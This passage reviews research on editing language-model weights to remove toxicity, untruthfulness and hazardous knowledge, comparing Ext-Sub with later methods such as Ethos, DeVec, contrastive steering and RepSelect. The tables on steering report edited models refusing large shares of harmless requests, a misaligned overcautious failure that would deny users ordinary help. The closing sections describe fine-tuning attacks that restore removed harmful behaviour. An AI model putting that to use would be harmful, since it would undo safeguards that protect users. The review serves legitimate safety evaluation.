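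The toxicity counts are also small. Out of 200 responses each, the unedited Alpaca expert gave 25 toxic ones, direct subtraction gave 20, and Ext-Sub gave 18 at λ = 1 and 12 at λ = 2. Treating the responses as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 12 percentage points for the reduction from 25 to 12. The interval for Ext-Sub's lead over direct subtraction (12 against 20) is about −1 to 9 points, so that lead could be due to chance. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt would be more precise, but Hu, Li and colleagues report only totals and averages, without error bars.

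A more serious gap is that the Ext-Sub tests left out the obvious comparison, the method Zhang and colleagues had used in that experiment, which subtracts only what the toxic training changed. That method had reduced the number of toxic responses from 20 to 6, while Ext-Sub at its best reduced it from 25 to 12. The two methods started from different experts, so these figures don't show which is better.

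### Other modules and models

Hu, Li and colleagues also tried Ext-Sub with prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short series of vectors that each layer processes along with the prompt. On LLaMA-7B, Ext-Sub raised MC1 from 31.7% to 34.1%, while direct subtraction raised it to 32.3%. HaluEval's QA score rose from 69.0% to 71.8% with Ext-Sub and to 69.8% with direct subtraction. On summaries, Ext-Sub scored 56.1% and direct subtraction scored 52.9%. Toxic responses fell from 13.5% to 10.0% with Ext-Sub and to 11.0% with direct subtraction, a difference of two responses between the methods.

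The results were worse on OPT-6.7B, a model Meta released in 2022. All of these modules are LoRA modules. The edited ones use λ = 0.2 for direct subtraction and λ = 0.6 for Ext-Sub.

| OPT-6.7B | TruthfulQA, MC1 | HaluEval, QA | HaluEval, Summary | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30.7% | 63.3% | 53.4% | 15.0% |
| Direct subtraction | 31.0% | 69.7% | 56.3% | 13.0% |
| Ext-Sub | 30.6% | 64.4% | 53.7% | 11.5% |

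Direct subtraction improved the HaluEval QA score by 6.4 points, while Ext-Sub improved it by only 1.1. The difference is probably not noise, since HaluEval has 10,000 QA questions. Ext-Sub gave fewer toxic responses, but every OPT model in the toxicity test, including the unedited expert, had a repetition score above 22. Hu, Li and colleagues set a limit of 20 for the main toxicity results, which would have excluded all of these models.

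OPT may tolerate subtraction better than LLaMA, which would leave less damage for Ext-Sub to prevent. *UniDetox* (2025), a paper on detoxifying models with specially generated text, includes task-vector subtraction as a baseline, and its results suggest that a value of λ that is safe for one model can badly damage another. At λ = 0.14, subtraction raised perplexity to 25.8 on OPT-6.7B, 72.8 on LLaMA2-7B and 275.5 on Falcon-7B.

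For the larger LLaMA-13B, Hu, Li and colleagues plot truthfulness, toxicity and repetition against λ but give no table of scores. They acknowledge that the method needs testing on more models, other model sizes and other faults.

### Removing both faults

Hu, Li and colleagues applied Ext-Sub twice, once to subtract the untruthful anti-expert and once to subtract the toxic one. They tried both orders, with λ = 1 at each step, and compared the results with direct subtraction at λ = 0.2.

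| Expert | Edit | TruthfulQA, MC1 | HaluEval, QA | Average toxicity score | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Direct subtraction | 33.8% | 70.1% | 0.157 | 11.5% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub, untruthfulness first | 35.5% | 71.8% | 0.115 | 7.0% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub, toxicity first | 35.5% | 71.6% | 0.097 | 5.0% |
| WizardLM | Direct subtraction | 31.3% | 76.8% | 0.200 | 16.5% |
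| WizardLM | Ext-Sub, untruthfulness first | 33.0% | 76.5% | 0.162 | 10.5% |
| WizardLM | Ext-Sub, toxicity first | 32.8% | 74.7% | 0.154 | 11.5% |

Ext-Sub reduced untruthful and toxic output at the same time. But Hu, Li and colleagues note that direct subtraction did better on HaluEval's summaries. Direct subtraction also did slightly better on HaluEval's questions with the WizardLM expert.

They found that the order mattered, especially for toxicity, and left the reason to future research. The short formula for Ext-Sub offers one. Let a be the anti-expert row that the first step subtracts and b the row that the second step subtracts. The first step gives

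v₁ = c₁v⁺ − (λ/2)a, where c₁ = 1 + λ|a| / (2|v⁺|)

The second step treats v₁ as the expert row and lengthens all of it, including the part that came from a:

v₂ = c₂v₁ − (λ/2)b = c₁c₂v⁺ − c₂(λ/2)a − (λ/2)b, where c₂ = 1 + λ|b| / (2|v₁|)

Since c₂ is greater than 1, the second step enlarges the first subtraction. For example, suppose all three rows are equally long, v⁺ and a are perpendicular, and λ = 1. Then v₁ is 1.58 times as long as v⁺, c₂ is 1.32, and the edit subtracts a with a weight of 0.66 and b with a weight of 0.5.

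The fault removed first should therefore shrink more, and most of the results fit this prediction. Removing toxicity first gave the lower average toxicity score with both experts. Removing untruthfulness first gave the better QA score with both experts and the better MC1 score with WizardLM, while MC1 was tied with Alpaca. With WizardLM, however, the share of toxic responses was lower when untruthfulness was removed first, by two responses out of 200. Several of the other differences are just as small, so the results support the explanation only modestly.

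Removing one fault also seemed to help with the other. The Alpaca expert gave 9.0% toxic responses after the toxicity edit alone, but 7.0% or 5.0% after both edits. Its MC1 score was 35.0% after the truthfulness edit alone and 35.5% after both. Perhaps false and toxic answers share something in the weights, or both edits may strengthen the expert, making it better on both measures. The toxicity edit alone reduced ability scores, but Hu, Li and colleagues do not report those scores for the doubly edited models.

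### Missing controls

The experiments did not test enlarging the expert module without subtracting anything. With rows of equal length, Ext-Sub multiplies the expert by 1.5 at λ = 1 and by 2 at λ = 2, so a simple control would scale the expert by those amounts and run the same benchmarks. Subtraction probably helps on its own, because direct subtraction reduced toxic responses with Alpaca without enlarging the expert, but how much the enlargement adds is unknown.

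The training settings make this control more important. People often train LoRA modules at learning rates about ten times as high as those typical of full fine-tuning, but Hu, Li and colleagues used a full fine-tuning rate of 0.00002, so their experts may have been undertrained. If so, strengthening an expert could improve it much as more training would, whatever the anti-expert contained.

The way λ was chosen probably inflates the best results as well. Zhang and colleagues tuned λ on a separate validation set, but Hu, Li and colleagues mention no such set and appear to have chosen the best values from the test results themselves. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. This affects both methods, so the fairest rows for Ext-Sub are those at λ = 1, the standard setting in the main experiments. With the Alpaca expert, Ext-Sub leads direct subtraction there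 by 1.5 points on MC1 and one point on toxic responses.

Anyone using Ext-Sub would have to tune λ again for each new pair of modules. The reported best values range from 0.2 to 2, and Hu, Li and colleagues list finding a good λ automatically as an open problem.

A smaller concern is that the same version of ChatGPT wrote the false training answers and judged the answers to TruthfulQA. An edit that only removed ChatGPT's style of false answer might therefore look like a gain in truthfulness. The judge was given correct and incorrect reference answers for every question, which should limit this bias, and the multiple-choice scores do not depend on a judge. The judged and multiple-choice scores both rose with the Alpaca expert but diverged with WizardLM, where the written answers, which are closer to how people use a model, barely improved.

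## Later ways to separate harmful from useful weight changes, 2024 to 2026

Later researchers shared Ext-Sub's aim of subtracting a fault without removing the skills learned alongside it, but separated the two in other ways. Their experiments also provide evidence about how much of Ext-Sub's benefit comes from splitting the anti-expert and how much from strengthening the expert.

### Filters and special training in 2024

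Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, cite Ext-Sub for the point that task vectors mix harmful and general knowledge. They separate the two by the size of the weight changes. They argue that a pre-trained model already has general skills, so training on toxic text should change those skills only a little, and the large changes should be the toxic ones.

Ethos starts with two LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. Training on toxic text gives an update T, the anti-expert, and training on non-toxic text gives an update N, the expert. The method then has four steps for each weight matrix W:

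1. Add N to W and apply a singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular input directions, the columns of a matrix V, and a set of perpendicular output directions, the columns of a matrix U.
2. Rewrite T in terms of these directions, S = UᵀTV. Each entry of S is the strength with which T connects one input direction to one output direction.
3. Set every entry smaller than 3% of the largest to zero and convert back, which gives a filtered update T′.
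4. Use W + N − λT′ as the new weights.

Gao and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B with about 23,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments and as many non-toxic ones. The table shows the results at λ = 0.6.

| Weights | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| W (original model) | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| W + T (trained on toxic comments) | 52.0% | 12.4 |
| W − λT (negation) | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| W − λT′ (negation with the filter) | 1.5% | 16.6 |
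| W + N − λT (expert added, no filter) | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| W + N − λT′ (full Ethos) | 0.0% | 12.6 |

The filter did very little. Without the expert, the filter left perplexity as high as negation did and removed slightly less toxicity. Adding the expert without the filter brought perplexity almost back to normal.

Gao and colleagues think the expert matters because it aligns the singular directions with the toxic update, so that the filter can tell general from toxic changes. That cannot be the main reason, because the unfiltered edit doesn't use those directions. A simpler explanation is that the expert restores the shared skill that subtraction removes. If the expert update N is g + e and the toxic update T is g + d, where g is the shared skill, negation at λ = 0.6 leaves −0.6g and the unfiltered edit leaves +0.4g. Adding g seems harmless, since the toxic update contains all of it and did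 not raise perplexity.

This supports part of the case for Ext-Sub, which also compensates for the subtraction by strengthening the expert. But W + N − λT is direct subtraction, the baseline that Ext-Sub is meant to improve on, and it worked well here with the expert at its normal strength. The experiment therefore shows that having an expert is useful, but doesn't show that strengthening it helps.

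A second experiment used the same 200 instructions as Ext-Sub's toxicity test. N came from training Llama-2-7B on Alpaca's instructions, and T came from training it on Zhang and colleagues' toxic instructions. The unedited Alpaca model gave 21 toxic responses. Direct subtraction reduced this to 12 at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and Ethos reduced it to 10 and 11, respectively. Perplexity and scores on five ability benchmarks barely changed.

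Ext-Sub's best result on this test was also 12, down from 25, although it started from a different model. Direct subtraction did surprisingly well at λ = 1, given that in the 2023 experiments it produced repetitive text when λ was above 0.6. The 2023 finding came from an untruthful anti-expert, which probably shares more with its expert than a toxic one does. Perplexity on ordinary text could also miss repetition in a model's own answers.

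Ethos also did no better than negation when Gao and colleagues used it to remove memorised text, a task for which they had no expert. GPT-Neo-1.3B could originally complete 44.7% of a set of passages from its training data word for word. Negation lowered this to 19.8%, and Ethos to 20.8%.

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) changed how the anti-expert is trained but not how it is subtracted. Their method, SKU, trains a model on harmful answers, including some paired with the wrong questions. It also pushes the model's predictions on normal prompts away from the original model's. Subtracting the whole weight change is then meant to reverse this drift.

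| LLaMA2-7B | Harmful responses | Perplexity on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 19.8 |
| Plain negation | 35% | 72.2 |
| SKU without the mismatched answers | 28.5% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the drift | 5.5% | 30.5 |
| Full SKU | 3% | 24.9 |

Most of the gain in safety came from the mismatched answers, perhaps because they made the anti-expert harmful in more varied ways. The argument for the drift is weaker. Close to the original weights, the divergence that SKU maximises grows with the square of the weight change, so adding a small change and subtracting it should disturb normal answers about equally. But real edits are not small, and the drift lowered perplexity on all three models in the study. For Ext-Sub, a better anti-expert may help more than a better way of splitting it.

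### Comparing the anti-expert with several other modules

Ext-Sub compares the anti-expert with only one expert, so it can easily treat a harmless skill as part of the fault if the expert lacks that skill. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the toxic update with several other updates. Its method, DeVec, looks for output directions that both the toxic update and another update can change.

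P₁ projects onto the output directions of the toxic update, and P₂ projects onto those of the other update. Applying both projections leaves a direction unchanged if it belongs to both updates, and shrinks it to zero if it belongs to one and is perpendicular to the other. The eigenvalues of P₁P₂ equal cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the closest matching directions in the two updates. DeVec treats a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, or an angle below about 23°. It then removes the shared directions from the toxic update and subtracts the rest from the original model.

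DeVec finds nothing in common between two updates with perpendicular output directions, whereas Ext-Sub always assigns part of a perpendicular anti-expert row to the general component. DeVec's threshold also gives users some control over what counts as shared, which Ext-Sub does not offer. But DeVec needs low-rank updates, or a rule for ignoring their weakest directions. The output directions of a full-rank square update cover the whole space, so everything would count as shared.

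Damirchi and colleagues made toxic updates for LLaMA-2-7B from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. From each update, they removed what it shared with other fine-tuned versions of the model, including chat models and models trained on physics problems or Roman history. They took their comparison figures from *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024).

Wang and colleagues edit rows, as Ext-Sub does, but only 16,384 of the 352,256 rows they consider. They train a simple classifier to find a direction inside the model that marks toxic text, then pick the rows that point most nearly in the opposite direction. Adding the toxic direction to these rows makes toxic text activate them, which steers the output away from toxicity.

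| LLaMA-2-7B | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| DeVec | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 (ToxiGen edit), 34.7 (RealToxicityPrompts edit) |

DeVec reduced toxicity far more than plain negation and damaged other skills less. But the negation figures come from Wang and colleagues, who trained their own toxic update, so some of the difference could come from how the two teams trained their updates rather than from removing the shared directions.

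A test with different sets of comparison models avoids this problem, because the toxic training stays the same. Damirchi and colleagues found the best balance between low toxicity and other skills when they used every comparison model. Other skills suffered most when they used just two, Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model and an uncensored chat model. They conclude that larger sets work better, but the number of models can't be the whole explanation, because other skills suffered less when they used Meta's chat model alone. Variety may matter too, because two chat models probably have much the same skills.

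This is a reason to doubt that Ext-Sub's single expert is enough. An anti-expert trained on toxic comments may learn slang or an informal style that an instruction-trained expert did not have to learn, and Ext-Sub cannot separate these from toxicity. Using several varied experts might help, but nobody seems to have tried that with Ext-Sub.

Neither Ethos nor DeVec includes Ext-Sub in its comparisons. Xie and colleagues did test it and found it unstable. They also argue that its extra step is unnecessary. Their modules overlapped so little that they added and subtracted them whole.

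That seems to conflict with DeVec's results, but both findings could be right. The overlap scores were averages, and a low average can hide a few directions that are almost identical. Xie and colleagues also worked with a model that already followed instructions, so its modules would have had less general skill to learn and share than Ext-Sub's experts, which had to teach LLaMA-7B to follow instructions.

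### Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger's contrastive weight steering, introduced in 2025, does not try to split the anti-expert at all. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, describe and test the method. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then adds the difference to the original weights W₀:

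W₀ + α(W⁺ − W⁻)

When matching rows are equally long, Ext-Sub's formula gives

W₀ + W⁺ + (λ/2)(W⁺ − W⁻)

With α = λ/2, the two methods move the weights by the same contrast. Ext-Sub also keeps the expert itself because LLaMA-7B needs it to follow instructions, while Kasliwal and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions. Steering's main advantage is that it exactly cancels whatever the two fine-tunes have in common, even when row lengths differ. In that case, Ext-Sub strengthens or weakens the shared part.

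The training data determine what is left after the cancellation. Kasliwal and colleagues trained both copies on the same harmful requests, one with refusals and the other with compliant openings. Ext-Sub's untruthful anti-expert comes close to this design, but its toxic anti-expert was trained on different instructions from the expert, so the two differ in subject and style as well as toxicity.

Even well-matched data did not make steering reliably selective. The table shows how often Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model from 2025, refused requests after steering. In each category, "harmful" requests are those the model should refuse.

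| Edit | Medical advice: harmful refused | Medical advice: harmless refused | Sexual content: harmful refused | Sexual content: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 47.8% | 0.8% |
| Steering, α = 1 | 47.2% | 4.2% | 83.0% | 3.6% |
| Steering, α = 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% | 99.0% | 32.2% |
| Steering, α = 2 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 82.0% |
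| C-Δθ | 52.2% | 9.6% | 74.2% | 3.2% |

When α rose from 1 to 1.5, the edited model went from refusing few harmless requests to refusing about a third or more of them. Ext-Sub's tests could easily miss a similar jump, because they measured toxicity and ability but not needless refusals.

Kasliwal and colleagues' method, C-Δθ, first estimates which parts of the network cause refusals, then trains and edits only those parts, which make up less than 5% of the model's weights. They compare it with steering at α = 1.5, which makes steering look very unselective. At α = 1, steering refused more of the harmful sexual requests than C-Δθ did and only slightly more of the harmless ones. On this model, steering's sensitivity to α is therefore a greater problem than its lack of selectivity.

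Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed as well. The baseline steered the same type of weights as C-Δθ without selecting the parts that cause refusals. On crime, the model refused 2.6% of harmless prompts with C-Δθ and 15.4% with the baseline, while refusals of harmful requests were 84% and 86%. On sexual content, it refused about 64% of harmful requests with either method, but C-Δθ led to more refusals of harmless ones, 7.2% against 3.8%. Each result comes from a single training run.

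Their experiments also give reason to doubt that the contrast always helps. Training Gemma only on refusals, with no opposite fine-tune to subtract, made it refuse 99.4% of harmful medical requests and 83.4% of harmless ones. Steering at α = 2 was no more selective. The contrast did help for sexual content, where the model refused 99.0% of harmful requests and 32.2% of harmless ones with steering at α = 1.5, compared with 99.6% and 68.6% after training on refusals alone.

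Kasliwal and colleagues scaled the contrast but used the refusal fine-tune only at full strength, although they could have scaled it down too. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from subtracting the opposite behaviour and how much from choosing a suitable strength. The Ext-Sub experiments have a similar gap.

### Whether the fault returns after more training

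All of these experiments tested models soon after the edit. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and this may bring the fault back. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested this on three models and five datasets. Three datasets covered knowledge, such as hazardous biology. The other two covered sycophancy and abusive answers about animals, which are tendencies closer to the faults that Ext-Sub targets.

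Sondej and colleagues compared their method, RepSelect, with five others, none of which subtracts a task vector. They limited how far each method could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, so that no method could win by doing more general damage. They then simulated an attack by training each edited model for ten passes on harmful examples used for neither unlearning nor testing. They measured the average probability the model gave each token of harmful test answers, and scored each method by its worst result during the attack.

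On Llama-3.1-8B, the other methods at first reduced abusive answers about as much as RepSelect did, but the attack completely undid their effect. Part of RepSelect's effect lasted. Its average probability of abusive answers was 0.128 after unlearning and rose to 0.178 during the attack. For hazardous biology, the average probability rose from 0.017 to 0.033.

The reduction in probability that survived on animal abuse was about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a 50-token answer would have about 0.1% of its former probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and the model could still give a different abusive answer, so the overall rate of abuse may fall much less.

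They attribute the difference to where each method changes the weights. In one layer of Llama, they found the 50 directions along which the model's internal activity varied most on hazardous biology text. These directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text, and many corresponded to common words or broad topics. Counting only weight changes within the directions they analysed, these 50 contained 34% of a simulated attacker's change, 33% to 41% of each rival method's change, and about 6% of RepSelect's.

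To avoid those directions, RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA module on the harmful data, much like an anti-expert, to bring out the behaviour. It then computes the weight change that would suppress the behaviour, shrinks the strongest components of that change, applies the rest and discards the module. Without the LoRA training step, RepSelect lost between 14% and 66% of its benefit on the two tendencies and on facts about real people.

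This is almost the opposite of Ethos, which subtracts only the large components. The two methods measure size differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they cast doubt on Ethos's assumption that the largest changes are specific to the fault.

Hu, Li and colleagues did not test whether further training reverses Ext-Sub, but there is reason to expect it would. The anti-expert was fine-tuned on harmful answers, so its weight changes probably lie in much the same directions as those from an attacker's fine-tuning. Ext-Sub subtracts half of each anti-expert row without checking for those directions, and an attacker with similar data could plausibly relearn what was subtracted.
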